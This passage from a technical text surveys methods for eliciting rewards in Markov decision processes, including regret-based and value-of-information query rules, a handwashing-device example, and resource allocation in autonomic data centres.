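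The 97 per cent is a share of caregivers, not of washes. If a company installed the device for 36 caregivers whose costs followed the prior, it could expect one of them to lose an average of more than 1 per wash. Minimax regret protects this caregiver too, but it gives the most weight to cases like theirs.

Both guarantees can fail without visible sign. A single mistaken answer can invalidate the bound on max regret. The Bayesian guarantee tolerates occasional mistakes but depends on the prior, the features and β, which the 2025 paper assumes the planner knows. The posterior is the safer basis for planning when errors are frequent and random, but if nobody can say which rewards are likely, the 97 per cent figure is no more reliable than a guess.

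A supplier with records of the handwashing device from a few hundred homes could estimate how the penalties for prompts and calls vary between caregivers, and use the result as a prior. But the first caregiver to try the device can give only a range for each penalty, and a uniform distribution over those ranges would assume information that nobody has.

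## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

A caregiver will answer only a limited number of questions about the handwashing device, so the device should ask the most useful ones first. The only known limits are still that p is between 0 and 1.5 and c is between 3 and 9. In this section, the device chooses among policies A, B and C without randomising. Researchers have proposed several rules for ranking questions, and these give different results even on this small problem because they assume different purposes for the answers.

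### Two rules for bound queries

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* tests two rules that need very little computation. Under one, "halve the largest gap", the device picks the reward with the widest range and asks whether its value is at least the midpoint of that range, so either answer halves the range. The range is 6 wide for c and 1.5 wide for p, so the device asks whether c is at least 6, the midpoint of its range.

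This rule pays no attention to the decision. It would ask about a reward with a wide range even if no sensible policy ever earned it. The current-solution rule takes the minimax regret policy f and the rival policy g that gives f its max regret, and scores each reward by

gap(s, a) × max( f(s, a), g(s, a) ).

The planner asks about the reward with the highest score, again at the midpoint of its range. If neither policy ever earns a particular reward, narrowing that reward's range cannot change the difference between the two policies' values.

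Here f is B, with two prompts, and g is C, with one call. The score is 2 × 1.5 = 3 for p and 1 × 6 = 6 for c, so the device asks the same question as before. If the caregiver says c is at least 6, B's max regret falls to 0.5. If they say c is less than 6, it could still be 3, where B's regret is highest, and minimax regret stays at 2.

Asking whether p is at least 0.75 would have been safer, because minimax regret would then be at most 1.5 whatever the caregiver said. If the answer is no, B's max regret is 0.5, and if it is yes, the device switches to A, whose max regret is then 1.5.

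The current-solution rule misses this because its weights measure how strongly a reward affects the two policies, but not which end of the range causes the regret. A planner could instead compute the minimax regret after each possible answer to each question, and ask the question whose worst-case answer leaves the lowest regret. With 50 unknown rewards, that would take 100 regret computations before every question, while the current-solution rule reuses the one the planner has already done.

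### The random-MDP experiment

Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. They combined each rule with both minimax regret and maximin planning, which gave four procedures. A simulated respondent answered every question without error.

Minimax regret with the current-solution rule did best. It reduced max regret to zero, which proves the policy optimal, in under 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. True regret was close to zero before the fiftieth question, so roughly the second half of the questions went into proving that the policy was good. After the first few questions, this procedure even produced better worst-case values than the two maximin procedures, which optimise worst-case value directly, because its questions had removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

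When questioning under the current-solution rule ended, the reward ranges still added up to 67.8 per cent of their original total. Largest-gap questioning with the same planner reduced them to 15.6 per cent, but regret fell more slowly. The current-solution rule led to no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few. This is good evidence that a planner can find an optimal policy with very little information about most of the rewards.

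This is weaker evidence about people. Halving a range eight times leaves 1/256 of its original width, so for p a respondent would have to distinguish penalties about 0.006 apart. A simulated respondent can do this by looking up a number, but a caregiver almost certainly can't. In the random MDPs, every state-action pair also had its own independent reward, so an answer about one pair gave no information about any other. With an additive reward, one answer about prompts would apply wherever the device prompts.

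### The expected value of an answer

A planner with a probability distribution over rewards can ask how much better its decision will be, on average, once it has heard the answer. This is the expected value of information (EVOI):

EVOI(q) = Σ P(answer) × V*(after that answer) − V*(now),

where V* is the highest expected value of any policy. To compute it, the planner updates the distribution for each possible answer, solves the MDP for the new mean reward, averages the results and subtracts the value it could already expect.

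With uniform distributions over p and c, the device would choose B, which is worth 6.5 on average. Suppose it asks whether p is at least 0.75. If the answer is yes, the mean of p is 1.125 and B is worth 5.75, still more than A's 5.5. If the answer is no, B is worth 7.25. The device chooses B either way, so the question has no value. The midpoint question about c also has no value, because even if c is below 6, C is worth only 5.5 on average.

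Asking whether p is at least 1.25 does have some value. The caregiver says yes with probability 1/6. After a yes, the mean of p is 1.375 and B is worth 5.25, so switching to A gains 0.25. The EVOI is 0.25 / 6, or about 0.04. No other threshold for p does better, because A and B are equally good when p is 1.25. The answer is hardest to predict when the threshold is the midpoint, but the decision need not change there.

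A gain of 0.04 is small compared with the 10 for a finished wash, but it recurs at every later wash, while the caregiver answers only once. Over 100 washes, ignoring discounting, the question is worth about 4. The device should stop asking when the best remaining question is worth less, over the device's expected use, than the time and effort the caregiver would spend answering it. Learning p and c exactly would be worth about 0.10 per wash, so no series of questions could be worth more than that per wash.

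### Information gain

Another option is to ask whatever reduces uncertainty about the reward most. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a distribution is, and the information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy:

IG(q) = H(r) − E[ H(r | answer) ].

For a yes-or-no question with error-free answers, the expected information gain equals the uncertainty about the answer. This is one bit when both answers are equally likely, and less when one answer is more likely. The expected gain is therefore one bit for either midpoint question and 0.65 bits for asking whether p is at least 1.25.

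The table compares these questions with a direct comparison of policies B and C.

| Question | Minimax regret afterwards, at most | EVOI per wash | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is c at least 6? | 2 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Is p at least 0.75? | 1.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Is p at least 1.25? | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.65 bits |
| Do you prefer B or C? | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.50 bits |

The comparison of B and C is the best question by the first two measures and the worst by the third. The caregiver would prefer C in only a ninth of the rectangle, so the device can guess the answer and learns little from it, but the answer settles the choice that puts the device most at risk.

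The midpoint question for p has zero EVOI because B remains the best policy on average whether the caregiver answers yes or no. The question still has value under minimax regret because a yes would give A the smallest maximum regret. A device using minimax regret would therefore switch to A after a yes, even though B would still be better on average.

The rules also differ in when the planner stops asking questions. A minimax regret planner stops when the regret falls below a tolerance, so with a tolerance of 0.5 the device could stop after comparing B and C. An EVOI planner stops when no question is expected to help enough to justify asking it. Information gain provides no natural stopping point here, because halving a uniform range always gains one bit, whether the range is 1.5 wide or 0.006. A planner that uses it needs a limit on the number of questions or a separate test of the policy.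 Halving the largest gap also needs such a test, but the planner can save time by running it only after every few answers, since the rule doesn't use the result to choose questions.

Information gain makes more sense when the answers must also serve later decisions, like the weights learned for heart transplants.

### Asking about policies

The comparison of B and C illustrates a general result from *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017). When a robot may ask its operator a single question with k possible answers, no question has a higher EVOI than the best one that offers a choice among k policies. For any question, the robot would follow some policy after each answer. Letting the operator choose among those policies directly must do at least as well, because the operator picks the best of them for their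 own reward.

A set of policies q is then worth

Σᵣ P(r) × max over policies f in q of r·f,

which is the value of letting the operator choose. There are far too many policies to try every set, so Zhang and colleagues build one greedily. They start with the best policy under current beliefs, then repeatedly add the policy f with the largest expected improvement,

Σᵣ P(r) × max( 0, r·f − the best value already in the set ).

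In the handwashing example, the set starts with B. Adding A would improve it by 0.04 and adding C by 0.07, so the device asks about B and C. For larger problems, a mixed-integer program finds each new policy without listing the others. The program has one integer variable for each candidate reward, which marks whether the new policy improves on the set under that reward, so its running time can grow very quickly with the number of candidate rewards.

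A greedy set of k policies is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ of the best possible value, which is 75 per cent for two policies and falls towards 63 per cent as k grows. This is a share of the total value, not of the gain from asking, so even a worthless question can satisfy the guarantee. In the example, the best two-policy question brings the device's expected value to 6.57, and 75 per cent of that is 4.93, but its expected value is already 6.5 without asking anything. The experiments are more informative. On a small grid where a robot collects rocks, the greedy question was worth nearly as much as the best one and took far less time to find.

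Few operators could judge whole policies, so Zhang and colleagues convert the policy question into one about short trajectories. The robot chooses trajectories so that the operator's answer will leave it least uncertain about how they would have answered the policy question. In their driving simulation example, the operator might want to avoid other cars or to hit them. Under one earlier rule, the robot shows the two trajectories that differ most. These keep to the far left and the far right, and both avoid the car ahead. A more useful question pairs one of them with a trajectory that drives into the car.

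In the rock-collecting tests, this method beat two earlier rules when the operator chose between two trajectories, but its lead shrank as the number of options grew. Zhang and colleagues also found that other rules can be better when the robot may ask many questions. With eight candidate rewards, three yes-or-no questions that each halve the candidates would identify the true one, so a planner that can ask all three loses nothing by choosing them without considering the decision. Considering the decision matters most when the robot can ask only a few questions. All these tests used a simulated operator who never made mistakes and a robot that knew exactly how the operator chose between trajectories.

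### Choosing what to watch

A planner that learns from demonstrations can also choose a starting state and ask an expert to demonstrate from it. In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues proposed two rules for choosing that state. Reward-EIG maximises information gain about the reward. PAC-EIG maximises information gain about where the planner's current policy goes wrong, and aims for the "probably approximately correct" guarantee, with regret limit ε and failure probability δ.

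To apply PAC-EIG, the planner first picks, in every state, the action most likely to be optimal. It then gives every state-action pair a probability for each of three labels: the action is no better than that choice, better by less than ε(1 − γ), or better by more. The planner requests a demonstration from the starting state expected to reveal the most about the labels. The threshold is ε(1 − γ) because a loss of that size at every step has a discounted sum of ε.

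Some earlier rules fail, including one that selects demonstrations passing through states where the expert's actions are hard to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail", a state that nobody can leave and where every action has the same result. The expert acts at random there, so the actions remain unpredictable no matter how many demonstrations the planner sees. The rule selected the jail every time and the planner learned nothing useful, while both new rules found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 test runs. If a caregiver reached for either of two identical towels at random, a handwashing device using the earlier rule would likewise keep requesting demonstrations of that choice.

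How the two new rules compared depended on the task. On a ten-by-ten grid with only two starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the policy visits it reached zero true regret within about 50 queries, well ahead of the others. Without the weights, PAC-EIG did no better than Reward-EIG. The current-solution rule uses such occupancy weights for the same reason. On an eight-by-eight grid where the task could start anywhere, almost every state mattered, and PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG and an older rule that asks about the states with the largest plausible regret performed about equally well.

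Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations, the first such result for experts who make mistakes. The proof shows that the questioning eventually ends, but the limit is far too loose for estimating how long it will take. With ten states, five actions, γ = 0.95, β = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 59 billion demonstrations. The experiments used only simulated experts.

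### Changing the setting of the question

The environment in which a question is set limits what an answer can reveal. If every route to a customer's door crosses grass, no pair of routes will show how much that customer minds grass. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot invent environments as well as trajectories. The robot samples possible reward weights from its current beliefs, keeps a varied selection, and works out the best trajectory for each. It then finds the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats this in different imagined environments, for example with some roads changed from asphalt to gravel, and returns the most informative combination of environment and trajectory pair.

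In simulation, Tung and colleagues tested ten sets of reward weights in each of three tasks: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and delivering food. They measured the correlation between learned and true rewards across a grid of possible feature values. CRED reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 on the three tasks, while a baseline that built its questions around its average estimate of the reward leveled off at around 0.6. Removing either the invented settings or the sampled rewards made the results worse. Choosing the settings at random also made them worse, except that random trajectories in random settings remained competitive on the delivery task.

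They then asked 25 people to answer six questions per task under each of three methods.

| Result (median) | CRED | Random trajectories in random settings | Average-estimate baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Reported workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

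Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer, although informative questions aren't necessarily easier. On the table task, CRED was not significantly different in accuracy from random settings, statistically. The researchers had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so that there would be a true reward to compare with. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a preference they have been given with six answers, but it doesn't test whether they can work out their own preferences.

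Correlation also measures the learned reward rather than the decision it leads to. It suits a robot that will work in many different places, but a policy can be optimal while much of the reward remains unknown, as in the random-MDP experiment. CRED also has to plan a trajectory for each sampled reward in each imagined setting, and Tung and colleagues list the computation this requires as a limitation.

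### Looking more than one question ahead

All the rules so far evaluate each question as if it were the last, which can make a planner stop too early. Suppose the handwashing device may ask only midpoint questions. Asking whether p is at least 0.75 has an EVOI of zero, so the device would stop at once. But after a yes, it could ask whether p is at least 1.125. The caregiver says yes to both with probability 1/4. Two yes answers raise the mean of p to about 1.31, and A then beats B by 0.125, so the two questions together are worth about 0.03 per wash.

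*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* deals with this by treating elicitation as a planning problem of its own. The problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP) whose hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The planner can ask a question, which has a cost and produces an answer as its observation, or it can make a decision, which ends the process. If P is the current distribution over utilities, the value of the situation is

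Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop can be treated as one problem. Let P be the current knowledge about the reward, and let V(P) be the value of acting optimally from there. Then V(P) = max{ value of the best decision now, max over q of [ −cost(q) + γ Σ P(answer) V(P after that answer) ] }, where q is a question, γ is the discount factor, and P(answer) is the probability of each answer. The second term is the value of asking the best question and continuing optimally after the answer. It is optimal to stop asking when this is no greater than the value of the best decision now.

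The planner stops asking as soon as deciding is worth more than any question, so it needs no separate stopping rule. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the value of a question includes the value of any questions that may follow it.

Boutilier illustrates the difference with seven possible outcomes, six arranged in a circle and one safe outcome. The person's favourites are two neighbouring outcomes in the circle, and each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the favourite. They value each outcome in their favourite pair at about 0.95, the other four in the circle at about 0.05, and the safe outcome at about 0.75. Each pair has a decision that leads to one or the other of its outcomes with equal probability, and a seventh decision always produces the safe outcome.

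Suppose the person confirms that they like a particular outcome, which leaves two pairs possible. Choosing the decision for one of them is worth 0.95 if that pair is the right one and 0.5 if the neighbouring pair is, for an average of 0.725. The safe outcome is worth 0.75, so the answer would not change the decision, and neither would the answer to any other single question. A one-step planner therefore asks nothing and takes the safe outcome. Two or three questions would identify the pair and raise the value to 0.95, a gain of 0.20. The paper subtracts 0.02 per question, which would total about 0.05 on average if the answers contained no errors.

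Solving the POMDP is hard because the utilities and the possible questions are both continuous. Boutilier approximates the value of each type of question with a quadratic function. Computing the approximation in advance takes hours (about three for a problem with four outcomes), but choosing a question afterwards takes a few hundredths of a second. The approximation is rough, and the program sometimes looped or asked about something it had already estimated well enough. The results, which Boutilier calls preliminary, show that one-step rules can fail badly, but not how often they fail on ordinary problems. In the handwashing example, a one-step planner that can choose its own thresholds finds a useful question immediately.

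### Answers that arrive late

A caregiver may be in another room when the device needs to ask a question, so the device must decide how to act for the person at the sink until the answer arrives. In *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh plan the question and the behaviour during the wait together. They score each combination of question and behaviour by adding up the query cost, the expected reward while waiting, and the expected value of continuing from the state reached when the answer arrives. They find the best waiting behaviour for each question, then choose the best combination.

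They tested this on a program that assembles a machine from three components, each available in three types. The program isn't told which types the user prefers, it can't change a component once it is in place, and every step before completion reduces the reward by 0.2. Answers arrive after two steps. The joint method asked about a component whose best type was uncertain and worked on more certain ones in the meantime. Waiting idle for the answer did worst, even worse than never asking, because the delay reduced the reward by more than the best answer could add. A program that asked its best question but otherwise worked in its usual order did better than waiting but worse than the joint method, because it sometimes installed a component before receiving the user's answer about it.

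Cohn and colleagues ran 180 trials with different sets of ten candidate rewards, and each program could ask at most one question. The respondent always answered correctly, and the only drawback of asking was the delay. They also reduced computing time by grouping similar posteriors and solving each group once. With 20 groups in place of 382 separate posteriors, the program did almost as well in about 30 per cent of the time.

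### Questions that depend on recent experience

People find it easier to compare situations they have just been in. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, build this into a thermostat that trades comfort against changing electricity prices. The thermostat asks what saving would make a given change in temperature acceptable, and the user answers with an amount of money. If x₀ and x₁ are the two situations in the question and d is the distance between situations, the standard deviation of the error in the answer is

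σ = k₁ + k₂ [ d(x₀, x₁) + min over past times i of (1 + δ)^(t−i) ( d(x₀, xᵢ) + d(x₁, xᵢ) ) ].

The first distance makes very different situations harder to compare. The second measures how far both situations are from something the user has experienced, and it grows with the time since that experience. If δ is 1 per cent per hour, the same distance counts more than five times as much after a week. The cost of answering has the same form, plus a term that is largest when the two situations are so alike that the user can hardly tell them apart.

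Once an hour, the thermostat can ask one question comparing the likely results of its best and second-best actions. It estimates the question's EVOI by sampling ten possible answers, scales the estimate up to the length of the trial, and asks only if the result exceeds the question's cost. Perrault and Boutilier compared this method with asking every hour, either without a limit or up to 200 questions. The table shows average rewards over 1,000 hours, after subtracting the cost of the questions.

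| Method | Total reward ($) | Discounted reward ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when EVOI exceeds cost | 892.1 | 64.6 |
| Ask hourly, up to 200 questions | 861.0 | 55.0 |
| Ask every hour | 663.9 | 48.0 |
| Leave heating and cooling off | 514.2 | 57.3 |
| Know the reward from the start | 1,248.4 | 124.6 |

Asking every hour controlled the temperature slightly better, but the questions cost the user $348. The selective method asked about 180 questions, which cost $58. The average cost per question was nearly the same, so the selective method cost less because it asked fewer questions. With discounting, both hourly methods did worse than leaving the heating and cooling off, because most of the cost of the questions came early and the benefits came late.

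A limit on the number of questions is a poor stopping rule when circumstances change. In a longer test that moved from winter to summer and back, the selective thermostat asked more questions when summer began, but not when winter returned, because it had already learned the user's winter preferences. The method with a fixed limit, which was 250 questions in this test, used them all in about 250 hours and had none left when summer began at hour 500.

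The weather data were real, from Austin, Texas, but the users were simulated and the constants for query burden and error were assumptions. If questions bothered people less than assumed, asking often would look better. The thermostat also never changes the temperature in order to ask the user about it, although Perrault and Boutilier show that in some problems a planner has to take actions it otherwise wouldn't before it can ask a useful question.

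### When the person is a player too

Cohn and colleagues describe their problem as multi-agent only in a degenerate sense, because the operator's way of answering is fixed. Assistance games drop this restriction. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Asking is then one of many ways for the assistant to learn. If the caregiver steps in to silence a prompt, the device gets evidence about p without asking a question. A caregiver who knows that the device learns from this may step in sooner to teach it, and if the device's model accounts for such teaching, it can draw a stronger conclusion from the intervention.

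If the person's behaviour is fixed, the assistant's side of the game is a POMDP whose hidden state includes the reward, and it is as hard to solve as other POMDPs. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a version set in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their assistant plans by searching ahead, guided by a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the reward. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. The number of actions measures how much the assistant helped, but not how accurately it had learned what each player wanted.

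## Self-managing computing systems as a test domain

Answering a planner's questions takes a caregiver's time and patience. In a data centre, a program can answer them instead. It doesn't get tired and avoids most human errors, but it may have to run a long simulation before it can answer, so there is still good reason to ask few questions.

### Systems that run themselves

Autonomic computing aims to build computer systems that manage themselves according to high-level objectives from an administrator. Paul Horn, then IBM's head of research, introduced the idea in 2001 and named it after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. Kephart and Chess (2003) argued in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that systems would soon be too complex for even the most skilled people to install, tune and maintain. A database may have hundreds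 of settings that affect its performance, and few people know how to adjust them. Tuning one large system can also have unexpected effects on others.

Kephart and Chess envisage systems made of many "autonomic elements". Each element consists of a resource, such as a database or a storage unit, and a manager program that monitors it, analyses the data, plans a response and carries it out. Administrators specify what they want and leave the settings to the manager programs. Kephart and Chess call this specification a policy, by which they mean a statement of goals and constraints, typically a set of rules or a utility function, rather than a policy in the MDP sense.

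A rule such as "keep response times under half a second" is easy to write, but it gives no guidance when there is too little capacity to keep every customer's response time that low. A utility function gives that guidance by specifying how much each shortfall matters. The administrator, like the caregiver at the sink, then knows what a good result looks like but not what numbers to attach to it. Kephart and Chess expected programmers to need tools for acquiring these specifications, though their paper sets out aims and doesn't test any tools.

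### Why a single value is expensive

Boutilier, Das and colleagues (2012), in *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation*, study a data centre that serves several organisations. They first presented the work in 2003. A program called a workload manager handles each group of clients, and another program, the provisioner, divides the centre's resources among the workload managers. Contracts with the customers set payments and penalties that depend on the quality of service. If workload manager i receives an amount aᵢ, its utility uᵢ(aᵢ) is the highest revenue it can expect to earn with that amount. The provisioner looks for the division that maximises

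u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₙ(aₙ).

To find one value of uᵢ, a workload manager has to predict demand, work out the service that each type of transaction would receive under different ways of sharing the resource, look up the payments, and choose the best way. Suppose there is only one type of transaction, requests arrive at random at a rate of eight per second, and each unit of resource can serve four per second. The simplest standard model of a queue gives a mean response time of 1 / (capacity − arrivals). Three units provide a capacity of 12, so the mean response time is 1 / (12 − 8) = 0.25 seconds. With two and a half units, it is 0.5 seconds. If the contract pays only for mean response times below 0.3 seconds, the manager earns nothing with less than about 2.8 units and the full payment with more.

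A formula is enough for this example, but in typical systems, according to Boutilier and colleagues, finding even one value takes both optimisation and simulation. Computing the whole curve may be infeasible, especially if the workload manager needs several kinds of resource that can partly replace one another. The provisioner can't do the calculation itself because it may have little information about how each workload manager works or what its clients are doing, so it queries each manager for the value of a few chosen resource amounts.

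### Dividing the resource once

Suppose managers A and B share ten units, and each has reported three values.

| Manager | Value of 0 units | Value of 5 units | Value of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Extra resource never lowers a manager's utility, because the manager can leave it unused. Any amount between five and ten units is therefore worth between 6 and 8 to A. An even split is worth exactly 10 in total, since both managers have reported their values for five units. But B might need only slightly more than five units to get a utility of 9, and A might still get 6 with slightly fewer. If so, moving a little from A to B would raise the total to 15. The even split therefore has a max regret of 5, the lowest of any division.

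The provisioner finds this figure by setting every unknown value to whichever end of its range makes the chosen split look worst. These values are the worst case against every rival split, so the provisioner only has to search for the best rival, which it does with a mixed-integer program. In an MDP with unknown rewards, the search has to cover the reward and the rival policy together, which makes it harder.

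The provisioner then asks A for its value at 2.5 units and B for its value at 7.5, the midpoints of the ranges that caused the regret. If A reports 1 and B reports 5, the max regret of the even split drops from 5 to 2. The remaining regret comes from the opposite possibility, that A could earn 8 with slightly more than five units while B still earned 4 with slightly fewer.

When the best division falls between the sampled amounts, the provisioner also has to decide who gets the remainder. Suppose it starts from a division in which every manager gets an amount it has already reported on, and two units are left over. These units have no guaranteed value, because each manager's utility might not rise until the next sampled amount. But giving them to A can still reduce regret, because a rival division can then no longer do better by giving A only one extra unit. Boutilier and colleagues find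 the most damaging rival, move the remainder to where it protects best against that rival, and repeat until no improvement is left. They do this for each starting division and keep the best result. In their experiments they used a faster approximation that tried one to three random ways of handing out the remainder.

They also prove that, against an adversary that chooses the utility curves, no finite number of questions is sure to bring minimax regret below half of the largest εᵢ, where εᵢ is the difference between manager i's utility with all the resource it can use and its utility with none. The adversary uses curves that jump from nothing to full value at one point, and it can keep the location of the jump uncertain however many questions the provisioner asks. Halving every interval for every manager reaches this limit after at most 2n(n − 1) questions to each of n managers, which is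 12 each for three managers and 24 each for four.

Jumps like those in the adversary's curves also occur in practice, because some contracts pay only above a threshold. The payments in the experiments were slightly smoothed steps of this kind. Unlike the adversary's jumps, a real jump stays in one place, so a planner can narrow down its location. Boutilier and colleagues compared random questions and the halving of every interval with a more selective rule. Under this rule, the planner considers two intervals for each manager, the one containing its current share and the one containing its share under the rival division. The planner scales each interval's width and utility gap, adds them, and asks about the midpoint of the interval with the larger sum.

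In sample runs with three and four managers, the selective rule reduced regret much faster than the alternatives, and regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of questions. Asking only about the current share worked poorly. Asking only about the rival's share worked about as well as the full rule until the number of questions grew. Asking about the midpoint also worked better than asking about the rival's exact share, which often lay so close to the bottom of its interval that the answer revealed little. These runs illustrate typical behaviour, and the study reports no averages over many runs. The managers used the simple queue model, so their answers took little computation. The study counts questions but doesn't measure how much time a working data centre would save.

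Choosing the questions also took a lot of computing. The time grew roughly as N^q for N managers and q questions each, so at 15 questions each, going from three managers to four would multiply it by about 75. The researchers had already cut the time by a factor of nearly 100 by skipping divisions that couldn't beat the best one found so far. They accept a heavy load on the provisioner to spare the workload managers, which makes sense only while answering a question takes more computing than choosing it.

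In *New Approaches to Optimization and Utility Elicitation in Autonomic Computing*, Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues (2005) introduced a significantly faster algorithm for calculating regret. They report that their new rules for choosing questions find near-optimal divisions with very little utility information. They also compared these rules with Nelder–Mead, a general search method that tries a few points and moves towards the better ones. Nelder–Mead needs much less computation because it doesn't calculate regret, but this also means the provisioner can't use it to find out how much better another division might be.

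### Dividing it again as demand changes

In the one-shot model, each utility curve assumes the current pattern of demand, so the provisioner has to ask again when demand changes. The model also assumes that moving resources between managers has no cost. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* models the problem as an MDP that includes both changing demand and the cost of moving resources.

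There are k servers that share N indivisible units. The state consists of the current allocation n = (n₁, …, nₖ) and the current demand d = (d₁, …, dₖ). An action is a new allocation m. The reward is

r(n, d, m) = u₁(n₁, d₁) + … + uₖ(nₖ, dₖ) − c(n, d, m).

Here uᵢ(nᵢ, dᵢ) is the utility that server i gets from nᵢ units when its demand is dᵢ, and c is the cost of taking units away from servers. At the start, all that is known about the utilities is that they never fall as resources or demand increase.

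The action determines the next allocation, and demand changes on its own. Each server's demand follows a separate Markov chain, which means that its next level depends only on its present level:

P(m, d′ | n, d, m) = Pr(d₁′ | d₁) × … × Pr(dₖ′ | dₖ).

Any next state with an allocation other than m has probability zero.

Because moving a unit carries a penalty, the planner has to account for how long the unit will be useful in its new place. Suppose the penalty for taking a unit from server 1 is 2. Starting at the next step, server 2 would gain 1 more from the unit than server 1 loses for each step that server 2's demand stays high. If high demand continues from one step to the next with probability 0.9 and γ is 0.95, the expected discounted gain is 0.855 / (1 − 0.855), or about 5.9, so the move is worthwhile. With a probability of 0.5, the gain is only about 0.9, and the unit should stay where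 it is. (This leaves out any penalty for moving it back.) A planner that used only current demand would move the unit in both cases.

How precisely the planner must know the gain also depends on the demand chain. With persistent demand, the move is worthwhile if the gain per step is more than about 0.34. With short-lived demand, the gain must be more than about 2.2. If the gain is known to be between 0.5 and 2, the planner can make the right choice in either case without asking anything.

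Regan and Boutilier tested an instance with two servers, three demand levels and three units of resource. The table compares it with a larger system of the same form, with five servers, three demand levels and ten units.

| Quantity | Test instance | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of demand | 9 | 243 |
| Possible allocations, which are also the actions | 10 | 3,003 |
| States | 90 | 729,729 |
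| State-action pairs | 900 | about 2.2 billion |
| Separate server utilities uᵢ(nᵢ, dᵢ) | 24 | 165 |

The allocations include those that leave some units idle. The number of state-action pairs grows very quickly, but the number of separate utilities grows slowly because the reward is a sum over servers. In a large data centre, finding a good policy would probably become impossible long before the number of unknown utilities became unmanageable.

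### What the server experiment measured

The 2009 experiment used the current-solution rule to choose bound queries about the rewards of state-action pairs. A minimax regret planner reduced max regret and true regret almost to zero after 200 queries. On average, it asked about 106.5 different pairs, or 12 per cent of the 900. A maximin planner using the same rule asked about just over 68 per cent of the pairs and did worse on max regret, true regret and even worst-case value.

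The true regret figure is more reliable than the max regret figure because it doesn't depend on the linear relaxation. Regan and Boutilier used this relaxation to keep each calculation under three seconds, but it can underestimate max regret, so the near-zero estimate doesn't prove that the policy was close to optimal.

The planner needed fewer than 0.25 queries per state-action pair, compared with nearly two in the random MDPs. Regan and Boutilier attribute the difference to the problem's structure, but part of it may reflect the number of actions. An unrandomised policy takes one action in each state, so it uses at most 90 of the 900 pairs here, or 10 per cent. In the random MDPs, with five actions per state, it could use 20 per cent. A planner that asks only about pairs used by a good policy or its closest rival will therefore cover a smaller share when there are more actions. Not every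 planner is this selective, and the maximin planner asked about 68 per cent of the pairs.

It is less clear how much computation 200 queries would require in a data centre. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question about a reward may not have an exact number in mind, but a server that has run a simulation has already computed one. It could report that number, or store it and answer every later question about the same situation without running another simulation. The amount of computation then depends on how many different values the servers have to compute. With two servers, four resource levels (from zero to three units) and three demand levels, there are only 24. If the costs of moving resources are known, 24 exact answers would determine the whole reward function.

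For this small instance, then, querying the servers for everything would take less computation than running 200 separate simulations. The experiment gives good evidence that minimax regret directs questions to the rewards that matter, but weak evidence that it saves computation. Testing the savings would require more servers, questions about individual utilities, and a count of the simulations each method needs. Regan and Boutilier returned to autonomic computing in 2011 with methods designed for additive rewards.

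### Answers from programs and answers from people

A simulated respondent is a doubtful substitute for a caregiver but quite a good one for a server, which also answers by looking up or calculating a number and comparing it with the threshold in the question. A server can make the fine distinctions that repeated halving requires. Its answers also should not confuse immediate reward with long-term value, because it calculates only the utility of a given amount of resource at a given level of demand. The results on query selection therefore probably carry over to real servers better than to people.

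The data centre is also a good setting for studying when to stop asking questions, because the computing time a simulation uses and the revenue a better allocation earns can both be measured in money. A provisioner could therefore apply the expected value of information directly, whereas the thermostat experiment had to assume a dollar value for the user's annoyance. Neither the 2003 study nor the 2009 experiment applies it. Boutilier and colleagues say that the trade-off between regret and the cost of elicitation needs further study, and that a Bayesian planner might need fewer questions. Such a planner would first have to learn which utility curves are likely, perhaps from the data centre's past operation.

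A workload manager can still report wrong utilities. If its queue model underestimates response times at busy periods, its utilities for those periods will be consistently wrong. Repeating the query doesn't help, just as repeating a question doesn't help with people who consistently misjudge probabilities. None of these studies includes such errors. They also assume that the managers report their utilities truthfully, which is reasonable when all the managers belong to one company and are designed to raise its total revenue. A manager working for a separate customer could get a larger share of the resources by exaggerating.

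The utilities in the 2009 model stay fixed while demand changes. This is better than asking again after every change, because a server that has reported its utility at high demand needn't report it again the next time demand is high. But the model cannot detect changes in preferences. If a customer negotiates a new contract, the old answers may no longer apply, and a planner that has discarded every other reward cannot recover.

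The largest omission in these experiments is the source of the utilities. A workload manager can calculate the value of faster responses because a contract states how much the customer will pay for them. People worked out that trade-off before the elicitation began. The experiments therefore test how a planner can efficiently find the consequences of known preferences, not how anyone could discover the preferences themselves.

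### Getting trade-offs from people

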